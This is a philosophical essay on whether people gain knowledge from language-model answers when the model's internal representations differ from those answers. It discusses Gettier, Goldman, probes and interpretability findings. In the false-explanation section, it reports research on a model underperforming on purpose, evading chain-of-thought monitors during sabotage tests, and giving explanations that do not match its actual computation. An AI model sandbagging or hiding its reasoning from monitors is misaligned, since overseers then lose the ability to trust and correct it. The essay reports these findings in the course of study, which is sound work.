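# Knowledge from language models whose internal representations differ from their answers

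## How people come to know things by being told

Ana asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It answers "Yes", and she believes it. Her belief is true, but whether she now *knows* that Canberra is the capital is a separate question. That question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what entitles people to their beliefs, and specifically to the part that deals with learning from what others say.

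A language model complicates that question because researchers can examine its internal representations as well as its words. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues, investigates the finding that a model's outputs and its internal representations of truth sometimes give different results for the same factual statement. Suppose this happens with Ana's question. The model gives a true answer, but its internal representations of Australia's capital indicate another city, or nothing definite. Ana cannot see this. She has a true belief, and the problem is whether the model's internal state can stop it from being knowledge.

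### Why a true belief can fall short

People sometimes believe a truth by luck. A man who guesses the winner of a horse race did not know which horse would win, however sure he felt. Many philosophers once held that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that this definition is too broad, because a justified belief can still be true by luck.

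In Gettier's first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he does not realise it. His conclusion is true, and he believes it on strong evidence. Yet he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and he based his belief on the coins in Jones's.

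Gettier's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that someone who is justified in believing one claim, and correctly deduces another from it, is also justified in believing the other. Smith reasons correctly. The problem is in how his evidence relates to the fact, and he cannot detect it from his position.

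Part of that evidence is something a well-placed person told him. Ana's position is similar in that she may have been sensible to believe the answer, even though there may be a gap she cannot detect between the facts about Australia and the word on her screen.

Plato raised a related puzzle about relying on others. In the *Meno*, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, travellers depend on a guide, and the question is whether they should follow him only if he knows the way or whether a true belief about it is enough. Travellers who only want to arrive may not care much which he has. Ana's case also raises the question of what the followers themselves know when the guide turns out to have been right.

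### Testimony and the ordinary picture of it

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in court or anywhere else. Testimonial knowledge is knowledge that a person gains by believing what she is told. The entry *Testimony* (2018) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives everyday examples: a friend's news, a newspaper report, a stranger's directions, a doctor's diagnosis. Most people who have never been to Canberra learned that it is Australia's capital this way, from a teacher or an atlas. The entry distinguishes testimony from perception and memory by its dependence on another person's mental operations, such as what an eyewitness observed and her decision to share it. The hearer cannot inspect these operations.

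Ordinarily, this dependence does no harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Epistemological Problems of Testimony", Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells you so. If all goes well, you now know it too. Greco (2015) remarks in "What is Transmission*?" that almost everyone accepts that a hearer can come to know something by believing a speaker who knows it and says it. People disagree about how this happens.

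The phrase "if all goes well" covers at least two requirements. You must base your belief that the bakery is closed on what Gretchen said. You must also have no standing *defeater*, meaning information that removes or weakens your entitlement to the belief. For example, you have a defeater if you have just heard that Gretchen has been abroad for a week and likes to guess. Some philosophers add that you need positive reasons of your own for trusting her, while others hold that you may believe people unless you have a reason not to.

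Gretchen might instead tell you that the bakery is closed without knowing that it is. She might have no grounds at all for thinking so and just happen to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is much more controversial whether you could ever gain knowledge from a speaker in this position than from one who knows, and a good deal depends on the details of the case.

To see why, consider a case that went well. Gretchen walked past the bakery, saw the dark windows and the sign on the door, and rang you to say it was closed. Three things could explain how you came to know this. The first is the causal path: the bakery closed, so someone hung up the sign, Gretchen saw it and formed a belief, her belief led to her words, and her words led to your belief. The second is Gretchen's own knowledge, which she passed on to you. The third is the reliability of what she said.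 Statements produced this way tend to be true across the situations in which people rely on them, whatever is going on in the speaker's head.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey said that people often imagine speakers passing knowledge to hearers like a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on a bucket of water without first having one, and somebody must have drawn the water from elsewhere. Lackey rejects this image, partly because speakers can reliably convey facts that they do not themselves believe. In her view, "we learn from one another's words," whether or not the speaker has the knowledge herself.

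Gretchen's case at the bakery doesn't require a choice between these explanations. Her knowledge comes from the causal path, and her words are reliable because she sincerely reports what she knows. The choice becomes important when a speaker's words differ from her inner states.

Suppose Gretchen reads the "closed" sign at the bakery but thinks it is left over from last week. She believes the bakery is open, but she passes the sign's message on to you without mentioning her doubts. The sign is current, and the baker is careful to keep it accurate. The bakery's closing still helps cause your belief, and the words still come from an accurate sign, but Gretchen does not know that the bakery is closed because she does not believe it.

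In a second version of the story, Gretchen never passed the bakery. She assumes it is open and tells you it is closed because she wants you to stay at home. By coincidence, it closed an hour ago. As in the first version, you hear a true sentence from someone who believes the opposite, but this time nothing connects her words with the closing.

People already treat AI output much as they treat Gretchen's phone call. Petruzella (2026) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that in many domains people assess this output for truth, challenge it and cite it as a source. That habit does not settle whether a model really tells anyone anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds considerations both for and against the claim that chatbots can make assertions. But even someone who regards the model as only an instrument can ask what its "Yes" is based on.

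### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. Text enters it as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with a long list of numbers for each token in Ana's question. At this stage, the list for "Australia" carries information only about that token.

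The lists then pass through the layers one after another, a process Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The list for "Australia" can then reflect that the question also contains "Canberra" and "capital". A further calculation refines the result, and the next layer repeats the process.

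After the last layer, the model converts the list at the end of the text into a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens before it (P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)). If "Yes" receives a high probability, the system will probably select it, add it to the text and run the whole sequence again to get the next token. The system produces both short and long answers this way, one token at a time.

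The numbers that the layers compute during such a run are the model's *activations*. They are temporary and specific to the text the model is processing. The weights stay the same from one question to the next and hold whatever the model has learned. Developers set them by training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides into two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next token in a collection of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In the second, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its responses, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

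Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the first stage of training rewards plausible continuations and puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. Other rewards come only later, so one cannot assume that a true answer comes from a stored fact. But Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model can only predict tokens because it learned by predicting them, which they call the redescription fallacy. Researchers have to examine a trained model to find out what it contains.

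### What it means for activations to represent something

Engineers often apply the word "representation" to almost any pattern of activations, but philosophers require more. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions. The pattern must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must also use that information, so that altering the pattern would change its behaviour in a fitting way. Researchers check for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to read off what they encode. To check for use, they change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

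*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, a sentence that began "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that the model had internally placed Dallas in Texas before it arrived at Austin, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. To verify this, they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California. They made a similar swap with the prompt "the opposite of small is", replacing the values that represented *antonym* with those that represented *synonym*. The answer changed from "large" to "little", which indicates that those values helped produce the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

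In Ana's question, an *internal representation* is a pattern in a model's activations that carries information about something and helps produce the model's output. It is not the same as an English sentence. Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same internal features for text in different languages, and took this as evidence of an abstract space in which meanings exist before the model puts them into a particular language. If that is right, a pattern inside the model could represent that Canberra is Australia's capital whether the model answers "Yes" or "Sí", and a researcher can study that pattern separately from the word.

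A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which is harder to test. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. The usual remedy is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs deal with flies, so when a bee sets it off, the state misrepresents the bee.

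For a language model, training would have to play the role of evolution. Millière and Buckner discuss the proposal that the second stage of training does this, because it selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. This bears on Ana's case because an activation pattern can represent Canberra's status incorrectly only if something would count as representing it correctly.

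A model can also represent something without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that models have internal representations is quite strong, but they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs would require. So a model whose answer differs from its internal representation isn't necessarily lying, or even contradicting a belief.

### Four kinds of mismatch

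A model's internal representations can differ from its answer in several ways. In each case, Ana types the same question, reads the same "Yes" and forms the same true belief.

- In the *absent case*, the model outputs "Yes" although no settled representation of Canberra's being the capital stands behind the answer.
- In the *opposed case*, the model outputs "Yes" while internally representing the statement that Canberra is the capital as false.
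- In the *substitute case*, the model represents something close to what the answer means, for instance that most sources name Canberra as the capital, and not the fact that it is the capital.
- In the *false-explanation case*, the model does represent Canberra as the capital and its "Yes" depends on that representation, but when Ana asks how it reached the answer, it outputs a description of steps that never took place.

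## How a model's internal representations and its answers come apart

Ana cannot tell which of the four cases she is in by asking the question again, but a researcher who can examine the model's activations sometimes can. Most of the evidence on the first three cases comes from probes, so it is only as reliable as the probes.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher starts with statements that people have already sorted into true and false. One collection in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) contains the true statement "The city of Surat is located in India" and the false statement "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic".

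1. Run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer, often at the statement's last token. Each statement yields a long list of numbers, written *h*.
2. Give every number in the list a weight. The weights form a second list, *w*. Multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products and add a constant *b*, which gives w·h + b.
3. Turn the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
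4. Adjust *w* and *b* until the true statements score close to 1 and the false ones close to 0. The language model itself stays as it was.
5. Score new statements that played no part in the training, preferably on a different topic.

If a probe has only two activations as input, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The probe therefore classifies the statement as probably true.

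Researchers test probes on new topics because a probe trained only on cities might pick up some peculiarity of city names. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. They chose which layers to read by repeatedly leaving one data set out of the training and testing the probe on it. They also checked whether a probe trained on plain text still worked on statements in a chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, a true statement outscored a false one about 92% of the time, and in the smaller Qwen 3 8B about 99% of the time. But the Llama result held only at deeper layers. At layers 24 to 30 the probe did no better than chance, so a researcher who read only one of those layers would have missed the difference between true and false statements that is clear at layer 56.

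A high score on such a test shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on a feature the model doesn't use and fail on one it uses. An internal representation must both carry information and be used by the model, so a probe alone can't establish one. Showing that the model uses the information takes an intervention like the swap of Texas for California. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a similar intervention by Li and colleagues, who made a model's answers more truthful by pushing its activations along a "truth direction" (the list *w*, treated as an arrow in the space of activations).

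Truth probes may also detect something other than truth. True statements tend to be coherent and to be the kind of thing people write, so a probe could separate true statements from false ones by detecting either of those properties. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe might do this.

### Hidden knowledge

Do models hold more facts than their answers reveal? Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this. They thought that a single right answer was poor evidence of knowledge, because a different phrasing or a bit of randomness could have produced another answer. So they looked at how a model ranks many plausible answers to the same question. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, give each answer a score, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

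K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and there are 3 correct answers ("Canberra", "the city of Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT") and 4 incorrect ones ("Sydney", "Melbourne", "Perth" and "Brisbane"). Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If we score answers by the model's output probabilities, "Sydney" scores higher than all three correct answers and the other cities score higher than none, so K = 9/12 = 0.75. If we score them using the model's internal states, the only error is that "Sydney" scores higher than "Canberra, ACT", so K = 11/12, or about 0.92. The internal figure in this invented example is 22% higher than the external one.

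Gekhman and colleagues call such a gap *hidden knowledge* if the internal measure beats every external one by a statistically significant margin. They used three external measures: the probability that the model would generate the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. Their internal measure was a linear probe that read the model's activations for the question and answer together.

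The experiment tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had a language model grade them all. The internal measure was higher for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. A smaller run with Qwen3-32B, a model about four times the size, found a gap of 12.5%. Gekhman and colleagues leave open whether further scaling would close the gap.

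One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives 8 pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in 3 pairs, the "True" test in 5, and the probe in all 8. The model never generated "Volvo Buses", the best answer, in 1,000 samples. Similarly, in 9% of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every incorrect one.

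To keep the probe from learning these facts during its own training, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject or object in the training questions reappeared in the test. Training taught the probe to tell good answers from bad ones, but it couldn't teach the probe which company makes a particular bus, so that information must come from the model.

These results concern facts that a model represents but fails to express. Ana has the opposite problem, because she already has a correct answer but the model may have no suitable internal representation behind it.

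### Disagreement without lying

Researchers noticed this kind of disagreement well before *Inside-Out*, and some described it as lying. In 2023 Liu and colleagues tested that description on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims written by crowd workers). Probes were more accurate than outputs in every case, but the gap varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% on BoolQ and the outputs 61.8%, while on CREAK the probe scored 71.0% and the outputs 50.4%, barely better than chance.

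They then sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

- In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "*deception*", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In *heterogeneity*, the output does better on some questions and the probe does better on others.

In one example, a model gives "yes" a high probability as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on the same model gives "yes" a low chance of being correct. Such confident disagreements were rare in BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK had a significant number of them, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. In most disagreements, the model's answer, the probe's prediction, or both were uncertain. Combining the two predictions did better than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which suggests that the outputs contained information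 the probe missed.

Liu and colleagues kept the quotation marks around "deception" because, they write, the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers a probe rated 70% likely to be right were right about 70% of the time. The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the probes had been trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers as well, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on BoolQ.

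### The absent case

A model can give a true answer without having a settled representation of the matter. It might have nothing stored about it and be right by luck, or it might have something stored so weakly that a change in the surrounding text would reverse the answer.

The best evidence on luck comes from wrong answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts to complete, such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may still produce "Portland". The researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word shifted. A small shift means that the answer hardly depended on the name.

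Cheang and colleagues called wrong answers with a small shift *unassociated hallucinations* and those with a large shift *associated hallucinations*. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and 1,406 associated ones. They then tested whether probes and other detectors could tell the wrong answers from the correct ones, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For LLaMA, the detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones. Inside the model, an error that comes from a strong association looks much like a fact. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

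This gives the absent case a recognisable internal profile, at least for errors. A lucky true answer should have the same profile as "Portland", with little information flowing from the name. Cheang and colleagues counted every correct answer as a recalled fact and did not look for lucky ones, but their data may contain some. They set the threshold between a small and a large shift at the average for correct answers, so some correct answers fell below it unless all of them shifted equally.

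Ana's type of question is also easier to answer correctly by luck. A model with nothing stored will rarely guess a stranger's birthplace, but it will get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. Still, Canberra is a poor candidate for an absent case, and Ana would be more likely to find one by asking about someone obscure. Unassociated hallucinations made up 94% of LLaMA's answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and 34% of its answers about those with the most.

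Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model can answer a question without having the information to do so. In Claude, a circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default, and features that respond to familiar people and things switch it off. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features and asked about Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model, Claude consistently answered that he plays chess. The same misfire can happen naturally when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The resulting answers are usually false, but if a question had only two possible answers, some would be true by chance.

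Dies and colleagues tested the stability of models' judgments about true statements. They asked 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Then they asked again, with 100 other statements placed before the question. Some of these came from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others were about invented places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They counted how many true statements each model judged true the first time but not the second.

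For cities, the two sets of invented statements led the typical model to stop accepting 51% and 53% of the true statements it had accepted before, and the two sets of fictional statements led it to stop accepting 27% and 17%. The losses clustered around ambiguous names (such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio), disputed political categories and rare terms. So the same model can give a true answer to a question asked alone and withdraw it when irrelevant nonsense comes first, which suggests that its answer was not settled.

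Dies and colleagues also ran a matching test with probes, where the losses were small, at below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. The first test put the odd statements in the prompt, whereas in the probe test the researchers relabelled them as true and retrained the probe, which left the activations for each test statement unchanged. True statements therefore remain easy to separate from false ones when the labels change. But the probe test didn't measure how the odd statements affected the activations when they were in the prompt, so the result doesn't establish that the representations of truth stayed the same while the answers changed.

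So there is good evidence that models give some answers that aren't based on any internal representation of a fact, and that some of their true answers are easy to change. But none of these experiments identifies a true answer and shows that it wasn't based on a representation of the fact.

### The opposed case

In the opposed case, the model represents "Canberra is the capital" as false and uses that representation, yet it outputs "Yes". Role-play suggests how this can happen. A model playing a character can output what the character would say while its representation of the facts affects other things, such as whether it later withdraws the claim.

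Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five of them general types from past eras. For each persona, they generated false statements that the persona would have believed and others on the same topics that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so any difference in how the model treats them should come from the role.

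The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B into character in four ways. Two used only the prompt, which contained either a description of the character or a series of biographical questions and answers. The other two trained the model further, either through ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character or through a longer procedure called Open Character Training, in which the model also learns from a written account of the character's worldview. For comparison, they tested models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many topics.

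They scaled the probe so that plainly false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The results for Llama were as follows.

| Training | Rise in probe score for the false claims | How often the model defended them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
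| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

In the emergent misalignment row, the rise applies to false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the defence rate covers a wider range of false statements. The other two rows cover beliefs from the persona's own time.

Ordinary fine-tuning and prompting both changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. When a statement was true and the persona would have accepted it, the fine-tuned model defended it 65% of the time. It defended the persona's errors far less often. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce, the model, speaking as Darwin, asserts that the aether pervades all of space. When challenged, it backs down, still speaking as Darwin, and admits that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

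The probe score also helped predict which claims the model would defend. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation is weak (r = 0.21), but it matters for the definition because it gives some reason to think the probe picks up something connected with the model's behaviour. Only an intervention on the activations could show that the connection is causal.

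This is strong evidence that a model can assert something it internally represents as false. But in these experiments the assertion is false and the representation is correct, as when the model plays Darwin and affirms the aether. Ana's case requires a true assertion that the model internally represents as false.

Some of the training moved representations away from the truth. After Open Character Training, Llama's probe scores fell for modern truths that the persona's era would have rejected, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The fall appeared with a probe retrained on the altered model but not with the original probe, so its size is uncertain. If someone asked a model like this to play a present-day geologist, it might correctly assert that continents drift while representing the claim as false. Sturgeon and colleagues did not run this experiment,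 and it would in any case be a constructed example, not much like a person asking a chatbot about Australia.

The closest thing to a natural example of a model that answers correctly but represents the fact wrongly may be in older data from Liu and colleagues. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident disagreement was rare on those two datasets, but CREAK had quite a few cases in which the output was right and the probe was wrong. Liu and colleagues call these "probe errors", which is reasonable because probes are simple instruments and do make mistakes. But the model may instead represent the fact wrongly, and this is hard to detect because the probe's score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would need further evidence, for instance that the model also reasons from the false claim in other contexts,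 or that altering the internal pattern changes its answers in the expected way.

### The substitute case

Most of what sources say about capitals is true, so a model that represents only what most sources say, or which reply is expected, will usually give the same answer as a model that represents the fact. Their answers differ when common opinion is wrong.

Cheang and colleagues report a closely related result. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, and a model can learn the association. It can then complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues count the first answer as correct, but the second is false because Obama was born in Honolulu. The same association may produce both answers. If so, the representation behind the correct answer links Obama with Chicago but doesn't capture the full meaning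 of the sentence.

This problem also occurs with famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most page views, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct and 14% were associated hallucinations. Among those with the fewest, the figures were 5% and 1%. A model has more associations with a well-known subject, and these lead to errors as well as correct answers. For example, a model could name Sydney as Australia's capital because it associates the country with its largest city.

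Role-play provides different evidence. Besides their truth probe, Sturgeon and colleagues trained one to separate the false statements that a persona would endorse from those it would reject. The cosine between the two probes' directions was −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. So a model's activations can carry information about what a certain speaker would accept, almost entirely separate from the information about truth that the truth probe detects. This does not show that the model's ordinary factual answers depend on the first kind of information rather than the second.

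The representation that the truth probe detects may itself be a substitute for truth. In Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, the historical falsehoods scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the average for plain falsehoods and 1 the average for truths. Fine-tuning added only 0.05 of that. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a different property in plausible-sounding errors. If plausibility alone can raise a false statement's score almost halfway to the average for truths, a high score for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is weaker evidence that the model represents the statement as true.

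Truth and familiarity are hard to separate because true statements tend to be more familiar. Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the models' own word probabilities and found that true statements were the most familiar, ahead of false, fictional and invented ones. Testing whether a model uses familiarity as a substitute for truth would require truths that people rarely state, errors that they often repeat, and an intervention to show which property the answer depends on. None of these studies combines such statements with an intervention, so although there is fairly good evidence that models *can* represent something other than the fact, the evidence that a particular true answer depends on it is indirect.

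### The false-explanation case

Here the answer and the representation behind it are both in order, and only the model's account of how it got there is false.

The standard example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who traced what happens inside Claude when it adds 36 and 59. They found that two paths work in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out its last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the units, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add by finding its own method, but learned to *explain* addition from explanations people had written. If that is right, the false explanation is a by-product of ordinary training and involves no attempt to mislead. It doesn't harm a user who relies on the answer,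 since 95 is correct.

When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. On harder problems, its explanations were sometimes more misleading. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead to the hinted result. The cosine example combines two of the four mismatches, since the explanation is false and Claude may also have no settled representation behind the number it gave.

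Anthropic says that even on short prompts this method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Finding no trace of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding a different one, as the researchers did with the sum. It also took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, so the work cannot show how often false explanations occur in everyday use.

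Many models now write long passages of reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model's documentation, "a substantial decrease".

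These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and that it found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text. A chain of thought can also leave something out without giving a false account of it. The tests measured whether a monitor could catch bad conduct, not whether Astra explains its correct answers accurately, so they bear on Ana's case only indirectly. If she asks Astra how it reached its "Yes", she has somewhat less reason than with the older model to assume that its written reasoning includes everything that mattered.

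The trend may continue for architectural reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that can pass a model's activations through the same layers several times, so more of the computation can happen without appearing as text. The safety experts it interviewed mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until humans could not follow any of the steps behind an answer. They were less worried that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

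## Accounts that require the right causal chain from the fact to the belief

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed that the characters in Gettier's examples lack knowledge because their beliefs have no causal connection with the facts that make them true. In Goldman's shortened version of Gettier's second example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a town at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and was driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true. Brown's being there played no part in causing Smith's belief. If Smith had formed the belief by reading a letter from Brown postmarked Barcelona, we might say that he knew.

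On the causal-chain account, a person knows a fact only if the right kind of causal chain connects that fact to her belief. Ana's chain passes through the inside of a language model, where most of the mismatches occur.

### Goldman's conditions

The simplest chains are perceptual. When someone sees a vase, the vase affects his eyes, and this causes him to believe that it is there. If a hologram of a different vase hides the real one from him, he still believes, correctly, that there is a vase in front of him. But he doesn't see that there is, because the real vase didn't cause his belief.

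Many other chains include inference. A traveller sees solidified lava across the countryside and infers that the nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the eruption left the lava there, he knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose someone removed all of that lava, and a century later a man who had never heard of the eruption laid down new lava to make it look as if there had been a volcano. The traveller then has the same evidence and reaches the same true conclusion, but he doesn't know that the mountain erupted.

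Testimony works in a similar way, with a chain that runs from the fact through the speaker's belief and words to the hearer, as in Gretchen's call about the bakery. The hearer infers first that the speaker believes what she said and then that it is true. Goldman requires these inferences to be warranted, meaning that the evidence strongly confirms the conclusion, and to match the actual causal chain. The hearer can leave out details, but he must reconstruct all the "important links" correctly. Much of what this theory implies about Ana depends on which links are important, but Goldman admits in a footnote that it is hard to give criteria for this and that it varies a good deal from case to case.

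Goldman's final analysis is that a person knows a fact if and only if the fact is causally connected with her belief in an "appropriate" way. The appropriate ways include perception, memory, a causal chain that she correctly reconstructs by warranted inferences, and combinations of these. He deliberately leaves the list open.

A common cause of the fact and the belief is enough, even if the fact didn't cause the belief. On Sunday a man tells his friend that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and on Monday he goes. His trip can't have caused his friend's belief the day before, but his intention caused both, so the friend can know about the trip in advance. If the man had changed his mind and kidnappers had then forced him downtown, the friend's belief would still have been true, but it would have had no causal connection with the trip.

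### Two errors that cancel

Goldman illustrates the reconstruction requirement with a misprinted newspaper. A reporter observes an event and reports it, but a typographical error adds the word "not", so the printed story denies that the event happened. A reader overlooks the "not" and believes that it happened. An unbroken causal chain leads from the event to this true belief. Goldman holds that the reader still doesn't know that the event happened, because the reader wrongly thinks the reporter's story led the paper to print that it did.

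The opposed case also seems to contain two errors that cancel: a false representation and an answer that contradicts it. But the newspaper reader makes the second error himself, whereas Ana reads the word on her screen correctly. A closer parallel would be a newspaper in which an editor wrongly inserts a "not" and a typesetter accidentally drops it. This reader sees exactly what the reporter wrote and is mistaken, if at all, only about what happened in between.

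Goldman doesn't discuss such a case, and his conditions allow two answers. If the typesetter dropped the word by accident, the link seems important, since on another day the "not" would have stayed in and misled the reader. At another newspaper, though, one department might always reverse every sentence and the next always reverse it back. A reader who has never heard of this odd code seems no worse off than one who doesn't know how a printing press works. Lackey's character Bertha, whose misperceptions and lies reliably cancel out, resembles the second newspaper. For the opposed case, it matters which newspaper the model resembles.

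### Ana's chain, link by link

Six links connect Canberra's being the capital with Ana's belief that it is.

1. Canberra is the capital, so officials, teachers and mapmakers write that it is.
2. Developers collect some of this writing as training text.
3. Training leaves traces of this text in the model's weights.
4. When Ana asks her question, the weights and her words together produce activations.
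5. The activations lead the system to output "Yes".
6. Ana reads the answer and believes it.

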